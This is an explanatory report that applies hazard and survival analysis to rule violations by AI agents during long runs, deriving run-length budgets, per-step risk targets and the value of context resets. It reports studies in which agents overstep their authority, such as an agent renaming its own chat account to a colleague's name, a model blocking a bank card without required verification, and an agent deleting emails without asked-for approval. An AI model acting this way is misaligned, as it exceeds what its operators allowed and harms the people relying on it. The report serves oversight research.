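# Run-length limits and context resets for AI agents under constant and escalating risk

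## What is a hazard, and which decisions about an agent's run depend on it?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by using tools in a loop. It reads files, runs commands or sends messages, looks at what happened, and acts again. It may take dozens or hundreds of actions before a person sees the result, and any of them may break a rule the operator set. How long the operator can safely leave it alone depends on whether that risk stays the same from one action to the next, changes as the run gets longer, or jumps once something has gone wrong.

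In reliability engineering, the *hazard* is the risk of failure at the next moment, given survival so far. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US standards institute NIST, traces this vocabulary to nineteenth-century maritime and life insurers, who needed it to set profitable premiums.

### How a run proceeds

A *run* is one continuous stretch of autonomous work, made up of *steps*. In each step, the agent reads its *context* and takes an action, usually a tool call. The context is all the text the model receives at that step: the instructions, the agent's earlier actions and the results of its tool calls.

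*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. The *harness*, which is the ordinary software around the model, assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of available tools, a note on permissions and the working directory, and the user's request. The model produces either a final message, which ends the loop, or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. The harness executes any requested call, appends the request and its output to the prompt, and queries the model again. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times before the model produces a final message.

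Each new prompt therefore begins with an exact copy of the previous one. Every request Codex sends is self-contained, so the prompt has to include any information the model needs about the run so far. The repetition also saves money, because the server can reuse its earlier computation as long as the beginning of the text has not changed.

Suppose an agent deletes a protected file at step 12. A record of the deletion is then in the model's input when it generates step 13, and remains there at step 50 unless something removes it. One violation could therefore plausibly make another more likely.

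### Failing a task and breaking a rule

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) specifies a task by its intended outcome, the conditions that must hold throughout, the actions the agent has authority to take, and a budget. Task completion depends only on the final state, while policy-compliant completion also requires every action to be within the agent's authority.

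The paper's running example shows that failing a task and breaking a rule are separate events. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent, an administrator in the company chat, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for an answer. It failed the task because it never copied the repository. It also broke a rule by renaming the account, because the task gave it no authority over the user directory, and this would still have been a violation if the agent had found the repository a minute later.

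A *deviation* is any step that departs from the correct course of the task. A *violation* is a deviation that breaks a rule or constraint the agent was given. The renaming was a violation, but the misdirected question was only a deviation.

Deviations and violations also add up differently over a run. An agent can often recover from a deviation, for example by reading the error after a mistyped command and trying again, and the run may still succeed after ten such slips. After a violation, no later step can make the run violation-free again. Wang and colleagues similarly treat an unauthorized disclosure as a safety failure whatever the final answer. A run of *n* steps is clean only if all *n* steps are clean, so survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with times to failure, is a natural fit for violations. It fits task success less closely, because success also depends on how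 well the agent corrects its own mistakes.

### Hazard and survival

Let hᵢ be the hazard at step *i*: the probability of a violation at that step, given that all earlier steps were clean. An agent that has reached step *i* without a violation gets through it cleanly with probability 1 − hᵢ. *Survival*, S(n), is the probability that the first *n* steps contain no violation at all, and it is the product of those chances:

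S(n) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₙ)

If the hazards at three successive steps are 1%, 2% and 5%, survival is 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.95, or about 92.2%, and the chance of at least one violation is about 7.8%. The steps don't need to be independent for this formula to hold, because each hazard is defined as the chance of a violation at that step given no violation at any earlier step.

If the hazard at step 3 is 5%, the chance that a run has its first violation at that step is slightly lower, 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.05 or about 4.9%, because a few runs have already had one. The gap becomes wide in long runs. The hazard at step *i* is therefore estimated from logs as the number of runs whose first violation came at that step, divided by the number still running without a violation when the step began. NIST does the same for products month by month.

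Cruder counts can mislead when agents run for different lengths. *MetaAct* (2026), a study of action constraints for language agents, had this problem in SciWorld, one of its test environments. The unconstrained agent often stopped within a step or two of an error and took only 220 actions across 20 episodes. The constrained versions took 625 actions and so had more opportunities to err. *MetaAct* therefore used the share of episodes with a violation as its main measure in SciWorld. In WebShop, where every episode had the same 15-step cap and the action counts were similar, violations per action and violations per episode led to the same conclusion.

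The share of runs with a violation also has a weakness, because it depends on both the hazard and the length of the run. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) measured rule violations by agents under pressure to keep working, and this pressure raised the median number of tool calls per run from 22 to 41. More violations per run could therefore come from a higher hazard, more steps, or both.

NIST reserves "hazard" for the first failure of things nobody repairs, such as light bulbs. For a system that is repaired after a failure and keeps running, NIST instead tracks the rate at which failures recur, since a repair may leave the system as good as new, better or worse. An agent that breaks a rule and keeps working is more like the repaired system. From here on, *hazard* means the probability of a violation at the next step given the whole run so far, including any earlier violations. The quantities that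 matter are then the probability of a run with no violation and the expected number of violations in a run.

### Three shapes of hazard

A **constant hazard** is the same probability *q* at every step, whatever happened before. The probability of surviving *n* steps is then (1 − q)ⁿ. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a constant hazard to explain why agents fail longer tasks more often. In his model, each agent has a half-life, measured in the time a human would need for the task. A constant hazard is memoryless, so the risk over the next ten steps is the same at step 1 as at step 90. Ord was modelling task failure, so his model does not necessarily apply to rule-breaking. He offers it as a rough baseline, with a hazard that rises or falls over time as the alternative.

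**Rising or declining hazard** changes with elapsed length alone. The usual way to describe it is the Weibull curve, which has a scale λ, here in steps, and a shape *k*:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ), with hazard h(t) = (k/λ)(t/λ)ᵏ⁻¹

The hazard falls over time if *k* is below 1, stays constant if *k* is 1, and rises if *k* is above 1. With *k* = 2, the hazard doubles when the length of the run doubles. With *k* = 0.5, it halves when the run becomes four times as long. The curve treats time as continuous. For an agent that moves in whole steps, the hazard at step *i* is 1 − S(i)/S(i − 1).

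The hazard could rise or fall during a run. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes "context rot", in which a model recalls information less accurately as its context grows. This might make an agent less likely to follow a rule at the top of a long context, and the hazard would rise. The hazard would fall if the dangerous choices come early, when the agent picks a method and sets up its access. Manufactured products often show both patterns. Their failure rate starts high, falls and stays flat for a long time, then rises as they wear out.

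**Escalating hazard** depends on what the agent has done. The hazard is q₀ through the first violation and a higher value, q₁, at every later step, when the run is in the *escalated* state. The supposed mechanism is that the agent loop keeps the violation in the context, so the model chooses its next action after reading a text in which the rule has already been broken.

Rising hazard increases with the length of a run, while escalating hazard increases after an event such as a violation. For example, two runs might reach step 60, one with no violations and the other with a violation at step 10. If hazard rises with length alone, both face the same risk at step 61. If hazard escalates, the clean run faces the same risk as it did at step 1, and the other run faces a higher one.

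Averaging across runs makes escalating hazard look like hazard that rises with time. Under escalating hazard, more runs have had their first violation as time passes, so the share of runs that violate a rule at a given step rises with the step number, even though the step number itself doesn't raise the risk in any run. Telling the two apart requires comparing runs of the same task at the same step, separating those with an earlier violation from those without. Even then, a difference between the groups may have another cause, such as some runs meeting a harder obstacle.

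We can't tell a constant hazard from an escalating one using records that stop at the first violation, because the two differ only in what the agent does afterwards. Until the first violation, an escalating hazard is the same as a constant hazard with *q* = q₀, so the two survival curves coincide.

### The running example

This report uses one numerical example throughout. A run has *n* = 100 steps. While the agent is in the clean state, each step has a 1% chance of a violation (q₀ = 0.01). After a first violation, the agent is in the escalated state, and each later step has a 20% chance (q₁ = 0.20). A step contains at most one violation, and the agent cannot return to the clean state without a reset. In the constant-hazard comparison, the chance is 1% at every step, even after a violation.

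These numbers are illustrative, but the run length is realistic for coding agents. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) tabulates 60 runs of 38 to 100 steps, with a median of 100, and 44 of them hit the step cap. The uniform 1% risk per step is a larger simplification, because real risk clusters around a few consequential steps. In the renamed-account run, only two of the agent's 98 actions changed anything outside the agent itself. A per-step figure averages the risk of such actions with that of many harmless ones. A long run can also be a symptom of trouble. Wang and colleagues note that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty.

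### Reset, compaction, restart and rollback

People use several words for taking an agent back to a better state. The operations differ in what they throw away.

| Operation | What it discards | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Reset | The context, except for a short handoff note if there is one | The task and the work done so far, including files |
| Compaction | The full text of older context | A summary of that context, and the files; the run continues |
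| Restart | The context and all the work | The task and its original starting state |
| Rollback | Changes to the agent's state and files since a checkpoint | The state and files as the checkpoint saved them |

A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the agent's state and files, and a *rollback* is the return to it.

Resets and compaction are less distinct in practice than in the table. In an engineering post on long-running application development, Anthropic says that compaction lets the same agent continue with a shortened history, whereas a reset starts a fresh agent from a structured note on the current state and next steps. But Anthropic's guide to context engineering describes compaction as opening a new context window that contains a summary. In both cases, the model reads a shorter text that an earlier process wrote. The hazard depends on whether that text or the files still carry the influence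 of the violation.

A reset may therefore fail. *Carry-over* (ρ) is the probability that a reset leaves the agent in the escalated state. At ρ = 0 every reset returns the agent to q₀, and at ρ = 1 a reset achieves nothing.

The four operations can affect only what the operator controls. Restoring an agent's own state would not change the renamed account back or reverse a payment already sent.

### Four decisions

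The *run-length budget* is the largest number of steps an operator allows before stopping, reviewing or resetting the run. If the aim is to avoid even one violation, the budget depends on S(n), and so only on the hazard of a clean run. The *per-step target* is the largest hazard allowed at each step, which the operator finds from the same relation by fixing the length of the task and the acceptable risk for the whole run.

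*Checkpoint placement* is the choice of when to save. Saving takes time, but a longer gap between saves puts more work at risk. A checkpoint made after an unnoticed violation also preserves the violation's effects, so the operator needs to know both how likely a violation is and how soon it will be noticed.

A *context reset* is the decision most sensitive to the shape of the hazard. Under constant hazard, a reset does not reduce the risk, because the next step is equally risky with or without the history. Under rising hazard, a reset lowers the risk if the growing context is driving it, but not if the later parts of the task are simply more dangerous. Under escalating hazard, a reset can help only after a violation has occurred, and how much it helps depends on the gap between q₀ and q₁, the carry-over and the number of steps left.

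## Does an agent's hazard stay constant, rise or fall during a run?

Researchers have studied this question mostly for task failure and rarely for rule-breaking. Their two methods give results that seem to disagree. The hazard looks constant or falling when they compare success rates on short and long tasks, but when they follow single runs step by step, errors become more frequent, and one error often precedes another.

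### Success rates on short and long tasks

The comparison of short and long tasks uses data from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR gave agents 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering, cybersecurity and machine learning, and timed humans on the same tasks. It fitted a curve of each agent's success rate against human time. The human time at which this curve passes 50% is the agent's *50% time horizon*.

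Ord treated the curve as a survival curve with a constant hazard per minute of human time. He reasoned that a long task is a chain of subtasks, and that failing any one of them fails the whole task. Under this model, doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so an agent that completes half of its one-hour tasks completes a quarter of its two-hour tasks. The 80% horizon should also be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32, of the 50% horizon. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent at the time, were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough given the noise, although he had not formally tested the fit. Human success rates fell more slowly than a constant hazard predicts, from about 50% on 1.5-hour tasks to just over 20% on 12-hour tasks.

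Gus Hamilton then refitted METR's data with the Weibull curve, in which a shape *k* below 1 means a falling hazard. He found *k* significantly below 1 for every model, which persuaded Ord to accept the finding in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). The better fit alone did not persuade Ord, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. The values of *k* clustered around 0.6 for agents, and the human value was about 0.37. At these values, the hazard ten hours into a task is about 40% of the hazard one hour in for agents, and about 23% for humans. Newer models had a lower hazard throughout, but their *k* was much the same.

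METR's own curve, the log-logistic, fits slightly better than the Weibull:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

Here *h* is the 50% horizon, and the hazard falls throughout if β is at most 1. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the average slope is about 0.6 per doubling of task length, which makes β about 0.87. The hazard therefore falls under both curves, but the Weibull's 99% horizon is only a twentieth of the log-logistic's, and the data don't favour either figure. A run-length budget computed from *k* is therefore uncertain too.

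Results from another benchmark are mixed. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) covers 23,392 episodes by ten models on tasks of four lengths. One model, Qwen3 30B, completed 75.8% of the short tasks. For tasks about four times as long, a constant hazard per step predicts 0.758⁴, or 33%, but the model completed only 22.2%, as if its hazard had risen. The average over all ten models fell less than a constant hazard predicts, from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, compared with a predicted 34%. It was slightly higher, at 52.1%, on very long tasks. Averaging strong and weak models together may explain part of this pattern.

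### How a mixture of tasks produces a falling hazard

Averaging easy and hard tasks has the same effect. Suppose half of an agent's tasks carry a 0.5% chance of failure at every step and the other half carry 5%. At the first step, the average hazard is 2.75%. After 50 steps, about 78% of the runs on easy tasks are still going, but only 8% of the runs on hard tasks. The average hazard among the surviving runs has fallen by two-thirds, to about 0.9%, although the hazard within each run stayed constant. Ord had already raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

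Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, worked out how much the mixture could explain. In Zhao's model, each task has its own difficulty *Z*, and the chance of completing a task of human length *t* is

exp(−Z(t/s)ᵏ)

where *s* sets the time scale. Here *k* describes how the hazard changes within one task, while *Z* varies between tasks. Zhao proved that a log-logistic curve with exponent β can come from any within-task *k* of β or more. Similarly, a Weibull curve with a fitted shape of 0.6 can come from any within-task *k* of 0.6 or more. Hamilton's estimate is therefore only a lower limit. The hazard within each task could be falling, constant or rising, and the curve would look exactly the same. When Zhao simulated tasks with a constant hazard and varying difficulty, the fitted Weibull shape was 0.53, lower than the typical value for real agents.

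A log-logistic curve can be a mixture of constant hazards only if its 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon. In METR's original paper, the ratio is roughly a fifth, which meets this condition.

Running each task more than once gives better evidence. If the hazard within a task is constant, two successes in a row on a one-hour task are as likely as one success on a two-hour task of the same difficulty, because both require surviving two hours at the same hazard. More generally, two runs of length *t* are as likely to both succeed as one run of length 2^(1/k) × t is to succeed. The multiplier is 2 for a constant hazard, about 3.2 for *k* = 0.6 and about 1.4 for *k* = 2. This relation holds at every level of difficulty, so it still holds after averaging over easy and hard tasks.

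METR's repeated runs tend to suggest a rising hazard. Zhao estimated the multiplier for five frontier models in METR's TH1.0 data release, pairing runs from different batches, and all the 95% confidence intervals were below 2. In the later TH1.1 release, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. Zhao also cites Merlet Echavarría's finding that the horizon for one run is about 2.3 to 2.4 times as long as the horizon at which four runs all succeed. With a constant hazard, it would be four times as long. In Zhao's model, the smaller ratio corresponds to a within-task *k* of about 1.6.

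Both results reflect how strongly repeated runs agree. In METR's data, the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% if runs were independent. But runs launched together may also agree because they share an infrastructure fault, which would look like a rising hazard, so Zhao paired runs from different batches. The model also assumes that the spread of difficulty is the same at every task length.

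The most doubtful assumption is that the first hour of a long task is like a one-hour task. This can't be tested on METR's data, because no task appears at two lengths. *Beyond pass@1* contains some evidence against it. One model, GLM-4.5 Air, failed before completing the first subtask in 1% of short episodes and 25% of very long ones. The paper attributes this to errors correlated across steps, but errors that build up late in a run can't explain a failure at its beginning. A likelier explanation is that the long tasks were harder from the start or had bigger first subtasks. Zhao leaves open whether the hazard rises within a task or human time is just a loose measure of difficulty.

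### Errors placed in an agent's history

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) avoided the mixture problem by keeping the task fixed and changing only the history. The model has a dictionary that gives each of 100 common words a value between −99 and 99. At each turn it receives a word, looks up the value and adds it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. A turn counts as correct if the new total follows from the previous one, even if the previous one was wrong, so one mistake doesn't automatically make later turns count as wrong.

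All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best of these, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. At a constant error rate of 1% per turn, it would take 69 turns for half of the runs to contain a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run went on.

The fall could have come from the growing context or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, accuracy was still lower than at the first turn, so length alone lowered it somewhat. Accuracy fell further as they added errors. The number of turns was the same, so the errors must have caused the additional fall. They call this effect *self-conditioning*. Their explanation is that language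 models learn to produce a likely continuation of their text, and a text full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely.

When the history was long but contained no errors, larger models were more accurate, and those with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100. But these models also became less accurate as the share of errors in the history grew.

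*Thinking models*, which generate private reasoning text before each answer, showed no such effect. Qwen3 models with thinking enabled were equally accurate at turn 100 whatever share of the earlier answers was wrong, even all of them. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce the right answer rather than continue the text, and that the models handle each turn afresh because the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns. Prompting Gemma3 models to reason step by step did not remove the effect, but this is hard to test cleanly because the inserted reasoning has to match the inserted answers.

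Sinha and colleagues also tried a shorter history on Gemma3 12B, a non-thinking model, by keeping only the most recent turns in its context. The fewer turns they kept, the better it performed. This is the closest thing in their study to a context reset. The result is encouraging, but the task suits resets unusually well because the model needs only the latest total, the next word and the dictionary. Dropping old turns also removes earlier errors and shortens the context at the same time, so we can't tell how much each change contributed. Asking the model to recheck its earlier total worked less well. It helped Gemma3 at first, but the checks soon filled the context, and it made almost no difference to the thinking models.

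Sinha and colleagues changed the history themselves, so their evidence that errors cause further errors is strong for the bookkeeping task. Their evidence is weaker for realistic work. They examined annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that about 20% of the failures in GAIA, 33% in WebShop and 48% in ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning, but they had no comparison group. In the bookkeeping task, the damage grew with the share of errors in the history, whereas the escalating-hazard model has a single jump from q₀ to q₁.

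Accuracy also falls in unaltered runs. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), per-step accuracy was 0.58 in the first third of long runs and 0.44 in the last third. The first error tended to come about a third of the way through, and agents rarely recovered from it. This pattern fits escalating risk, but it would also fit a growing context or harder steps near the end.

### Off-path tool calls in ordinary runs

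Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, looked for self-reinforcing errors in more realistic tasks. The data come from Toolathlon, a benchmark in which 22 models each attempted 108 tasks three times, using applications such as calendars, spreadsheets and online shops. Lee selected the 515 model-task pairs in which the model succeeded in some runs and failed in others. Comparing runs within a pair keeps the model and the task fixed.

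For each task, Lee defined a *canonical path* as the set of tools that more than half of the successful runs used, and counted a call to any other tool as off-path. An off-path call raised the probability that the next call was off-path by 22.7 percentage points, against a baseline of 18.1%. This estimate uses 35,045 pairs of consecutive calls and adjusts for each run's average, so the increase isn't merely due to some runs being worse throughout.

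Lee concludes that off-path calls cause more off-path calls, and that this drift causes failure. Lee's first argument is that the runs within a pair differ only through random sampling. But that randomness affects everything in a run, including which obstacles the agent meets. For example, if a web page fails to load, the agent may need unusual tools and may also be more likely to fail. Lee acknowledges that an unobserved factor like this could explain the link between off-path calls and success.

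Consecutive off-path calls may also come from a single decision. An agent that chooses an unusual tool often has to call it several times to get anything done, and Lee reports that agents retried the same failed tool in about 47% of error events. In Lee's example, a run followed the same path as a successful one for five steps, fetched a web page in the wrong format at the sixth, and then made 32 more off-path calls. Each call could have made the next more likely, or the agent could have been stuck on one bad approach.

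Successful and failed runs followed the canonical path about equally closely through the first half, and a clear gap appeared only towards the end. Lee sees this as gradual drift leading to failure, but failure could also produce the gap. The measure penalises a run for leaving out canonical tools, and an agent that gets stuck may never reach the tools for the final steps, such as writing the output file.

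Another of Lee's tests raises doubts about a lasting escalated state. Lee compared runs whose first off-path call came early with runs where it came late. The comparison did not meet its own conditions, because the early group was already following the path less closely before that call. If the first off-path call put a run into a permanently worse state, earlier ones should do more harm, but their timing had almost no correlation with success (r = −0.02). The 22.7-point effect applies only to the next call. If the influence passes only from one call to the next, it shrinks to about 5 points after two calls and 1 point after three.

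Lee also estimated the benefit of a monitor that would check each run at 75% of its length and restart the third that had followed the canonical path least closely. Their success rate would rise from 44.9% to 53.7% by this estimate. Lee did not restart any runs, so the figure comes from a statistical model. It assumes that restarted runs would follow the path as closely as successful runs do, although some of them would fail.

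Lee's counts allow a simpler estimate. Of the 515 pairs, 267 had one success in three runs and 248 had two, so 49.4% of runs succeeded. If a restarted run does as well as an average one, the gain is about 4.5 points, roughly half of Lee's figure, and restarting discards the first three-quarters of the original run. Even that smaller gain applies only to tasks that the model sometimes completes. In 65% of all model-task pairs, the model failed all three times, and a monitor wouldn't be able to identify those tasks in advance.

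### Why falling and rising hazards can both appear

The step-by-step findings would be compatible with METR's curve even without the mixture of tasks, because METR records only whether the whole run succeeded. If the first serious error ruins the task, the curve can't show that error's effect on later ones. Records that stop at the first violation can't show escalation for the same reason.

The studies also measure length in different units. METR uses the minutes a task takes a human, Sinha and colleagues count turns, and Lee counts tool calls. A stuck agent can make dozens of calls on a task that takes a human ten minutes, so its errors may accumulate while the task's length on METR's scale stays the same.

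Wang and colleagues studied when the first error occurs, using a language model to locate the fault that led to failure in each of 95 failed runs. The median fault came 18% of the way through the run. If runs had a fixed length, a constant hazard would put the median that early only if about 98% of all runs, including successful ones, contained such a fault. A hazard that starts high and falls would explain the early median more easily. But failed runs often continue long after the fault, which makes the fault seem earlier as a share of the run. An agent, tool or checker flagged a deviation in 31% of these failed runs, but no response removed its effects.

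### Repeated rule violations

A mixture of safe and risky runs can also make violations cluster, even when no violation causes another. Suppose one run in twenty has a 20% chance of a violation at every step, perhaps because its task gives the agent a reason to break a rule, and the other nineteen never have one. At the first step, 1% of all runs have a violation. Among those runs, the chance of another at the next step is 20%. Both figures match the running example, but here a reset after the violation would not lower the risk, because the risk comes from the task.

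Over 100 steps, about 5% of runs in the mixture have at least one violation, compared with 63% under escalating hazard. Real runs probably involve some of both, and then survival curves may not tell them apart, but randomly assigning resets after violations would.

Some situations provoke violations repeatedly. In *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs* (2026), models continued several times from the same point in a task. Gemini 3.1 Pro broke a rule at least once at 6 of 18 such points, and at least twice at 4 of them. At one point involving a stolen bank card, it permanently blocked the card without the required verification in all three repetitions, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Fable 5 avoided this violation. Instructions can have a similar effect. In 439 pairs of runs in *Unfinished-Bench*, the agent committed a violation only when under pressure to keep working. In about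 half of these pairs, the agent had received no reminder to continue, so the initial instructions were enough to provoke the violation.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare the chance of another violation after a first one with the chance of a violation in a clean run. The closest studies report when violations happen, and their results disagree. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), 12 runs by Claude Opus 4.6 contained a violation. In 10 of them, the first violation came before any compaction, typically within about the first 30 of some 1,400 steps. This suggests either that the hazard starts high and falls, or that a few runs were risky from the start.

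*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) reports the opposite pattern. Agents worked with files whose locks could change during the episode. None of the agents in the main conditions broke the rule before the first announced change. After that, agents that answered directly broke it more and more often, while agents that reasoned first rarely did. The direct agents also made mistakes with files whose locks had never changed, in 12.8% of attempts for Qwen3-8B and 10.1% for Qwen3.5-9B. With reasoning, the rates were at most 0.4% and 1.7%. This resembles the result for thinking models in the bookkeeping task. But the growing number of lock changes could explain the rise in violations, even if earlier violations had no effect on later ones.

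*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026), the largest survival analysis, ran 84,540 episodes of up to 20 steps in which agents could take a small reward immediately or wait for a larger one. Taking the small reward ended the episode, so the analysis can't measure repetition. Agents took it at the start in about 6.2% of episodes and had taken it by the end in 17.6% (or 16.6%, based on the count of 14,025 early claims). The hazard after the start therefore averaged only 0.6% to 0.7% per step. This apparent steep fall is for eight models and 64 experimental conditions combined, and some of the models took the reward mostly at the start. Taking the reward early was also allowed, so it is at most a rough proxy for breaking a rule.

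There is some evidence that the history itself can cause violations. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) cites work by Rodríguez Salgado in which unsafe actions inserted into the context steered models towards unsafe choices. This is similar to the error-injection experiment, though the model had not chosen the inserted actions itself. The paper's own finding fits the escalating-hazard model less well, because an agent's *correct* decision on one item made a violation on a similar item more likely later in the same session. A rule that resets the context only after a violation would not trigger in this case, because no violation has occurred yet.

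There is thus much less evidence on repeated violations than on task errors, which have been studied in a controlled experiment and across tens of thousands of consecutive tool calls. No direct measurement supports the running example's assumed jump from 1% to 20%. That jump is also far steeper than the increase in Lee's data, where the chance of another off-path call rose from about 18% to 41%.

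## How long may a run be, and how reliable must each step be?

The evidence doesn't establish which kind of hazard an agent faces, but for each kind an operator can still calculate a maximum run length from an acceptable level of risk, or a maximum hazard per step from a planned run length. The result also depends on whether the operator wants to limit the chance of any violation, the number of violations, or the chance of irreparable harm.

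### Limiting the chance of any violation

Suppose an operator accepts a probability δ of at least one violation during a run. Under a constant hazard *h*, all *n* steps are clean with probability (1 − h)ⁿ, and this must be at least 1 − δ. Taking logarithms gives the run-length budget:

n = ln(1 − δ) / ln(1 − h)

The operator rounds this down to a whole number of steps. In the running example *h* is 1%, so the exact formula gives 5.1 steps for a 5% limit, or 5 after rounding. The planned run of 100 steps has a 63% chance of a violation. When δ and *h* are small, the budget is about δ/*h*. This approximation is too strict when δ is large. For a 50% limit it gives 50 steps, while the exact formula gives 68.

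Sinha and colleagues derive the same formula for task success, assuming that every step is equally accurate and the agent never corrects an error. They use it to argue that small gains in accuracy matter a great deal once accuracy is high. For example, raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% lengthens the run that succeeds half the time from about 69 steps to about 693.

Solving for *h* gives the per-step target:

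h = 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/n), or about δ/n

For a 500-step run to have a 99% chance of no violations, the hazard per step must be about 2 in 100,000, which is 500 times lower than the running example's 1%. A ten-step run needs a hazard of 1 in 1,000 to meet the same target. Wang and colleagues cite a survey of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before intervention.

Real hazards vary from step to step, but the formula still gives a bound. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* that if the hazard of a clean run never falls below ε, the chance of a violation within *n* steps is at least 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. The proof doesn't require the steps to be independent. By the same argument, if the hazard of a clean run never rises above *h*, the run stays clean for *n* steps with probability at least (1 − h)ⁿ. An operator who knows only the worst-case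 hazard can therefore compute a safe run length.

If the hazard never drops below some fixed positive level, the chance of a clean run shrinks toward zero as the run gets longer. A falling hazard prevents this only if it falls fast enough. If the hazard at step *i* is 1/(i + 1), the chance of a clean run of n steps is 1/(n + 1), which still shrinks toward zero, but if the hazard is 1/(i + 1)², the chance never drops below one half. Under a Weibull curve, the chance shrinks toward zero for any *k*, even one well below 1.

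Shen and colleagues count only the steps at which the agent could break the rule, which changes the per-step target. For the renamed-account run, a 99% target allows a hazard of 0.5% at each of the two actions that changed anything outside the agent, or about 0.01% per action if the operator spreads the allowance over all 98 actions.

Their benchmark measures the risk per resumed task. In one scenario, a user tells the agent to ask for approval before deleting any email, talks to it about other things, and then asks it to continue cleaning the inbox. GPT-5.5 finished the task but broke the rule in 12.4% of cases when the intervening conversation was long and the user didn't repeat the rule, compared with 1.0% when the user repeated it. If every resumed task carried the same risk, a 5% limit would allow five tasks with the reminder and none without it.

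### Limiting the number of violations

Escalation begins only after a first violation, so with *h* = q₀ it does not change how many steps a run may take under a limit on the chance of any violation. In the running example, a 5% limit allows 5 steps under both models.

The models differ in how many violations they predict. At step *i*, the hazard is q₀ if the previous *i* − 1 steps were all clean, and q₁ otherwise. Averaging over both possibilities, the probability of a violation at step *i* is

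pᵢ = q₁ − (q₁ − q₀)(1 − q₀)^(i−1)

and adding this up over *n* steps gives the expected number of violations:

E(n) = q₁n − (q₁ − q₀)(1 − (1 − q₀)ⁿ)/q₀

Over 100 steps, the running example has 8.0 expected violations under escalating hazard and 1 under constant hazard. If the operator accepts at most one expected violation, the run may last 100 steps under constant hazard and 29 under escalating hazard.

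When q₀n is small, (1 − q₀)^(i−1) is close to 1 − (i − 1)q₀, and the sum simplifies to

E(n) ≈ q₀n + q₀(q₁ − q₀)·n(n − 1)/2

The first term is the count under constant hazard, and the second is the extra count from escalation. A run of *n* steps contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs of an earlier and a later step. In each pair, the earlier step starts the escalation with a probability of about q₀. If it does, the hazard at the later step rises by q₁ − q₀.

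Doubling the length of a run doubles the first term but roughly quadruples the second. The two terms are equal at 1 + 2/(q₁ − q₀) steps, or between 11 and 12 in the running example. In any longer run, most of the expected violations come from escalation. The approximation overstates the count, so it gives a conservative budget of 28 steps instead of 29. For 100 steps, however, it gives 10.4 violations instead of 8.0, so the exact formula is better for long runs.

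The next example is also a run of 500 steps, but with a limit of 0.01 expected violations, q₁ = 0.20 and no reset. The expected number of violations is approximately q₀ × (500 + 0.20 × 124,750), or 25,450q₀, so q₀ can be at most about 4 in 10 million. Under constant hazard, q₀ could be 2 in 100,000, about 50 times as high. An agent that only just met the constant-hazard target would have about 0.5 expected violations per run if its hazard escalated at this rate.

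| Requirement | Constant hazard | Escalating hazard, no reset |
|---|---|---|
| Longest run with at most a 5% chance of any violation, at a clean hazard of 1% | 5 steps | 5 steps |
| Longest run with at most 0.05 expected violations, at a clean hazard of 1% | 5 steps | 3 steps |
| Longest run with at most 1 expected violation, at a clean hazard of 1% | 100 steps | 29 steps |
| Clean hazard for at most a 1% chance of any violation in 500 steps | 2 in 100,000 | 2 in 100,000 |
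| Clean hazard for at most 0.01 expected violations in 500 steps | 2 in 100,000 | 4 in 10 million |

At a q₀ of 4 in 10 million, only about one run in 5,000 contains any violation, but a run with a violation averages about 51 of them. This stricter target therefore makes sense if each violation adds to the harm, as when an agent sends unauthorized messages to one customer after another. If the first violation does all the damage, such as publishing a password, the operator should limit the chance of any violation, and a q₀ of 2 in 100,000 is enough.

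The stricter target also depends heavily on the assumed q₁. If q₁ were 5% instead of 20%, q₀ could be about 1.5 in a million, nearly four times as high. Resetting or stopping the run after a violation would relax the target further by reducing the second term of the approximation.

### Budgets when the hazard changes with length

For the Weibull curve, the budget is the time at which survival has fallen to 1 − δ:

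t = λ(−ln(1 − δ))^(1/k)

It is often easier to start from the 50% horizon, T₅₀, than from the scale λ. Setting survival to one half gives T₅₀ = λ(ln 2)^(1/k), so

t = T₅₀ × (−ln(1 − δ) / ln 2)^(1/k)

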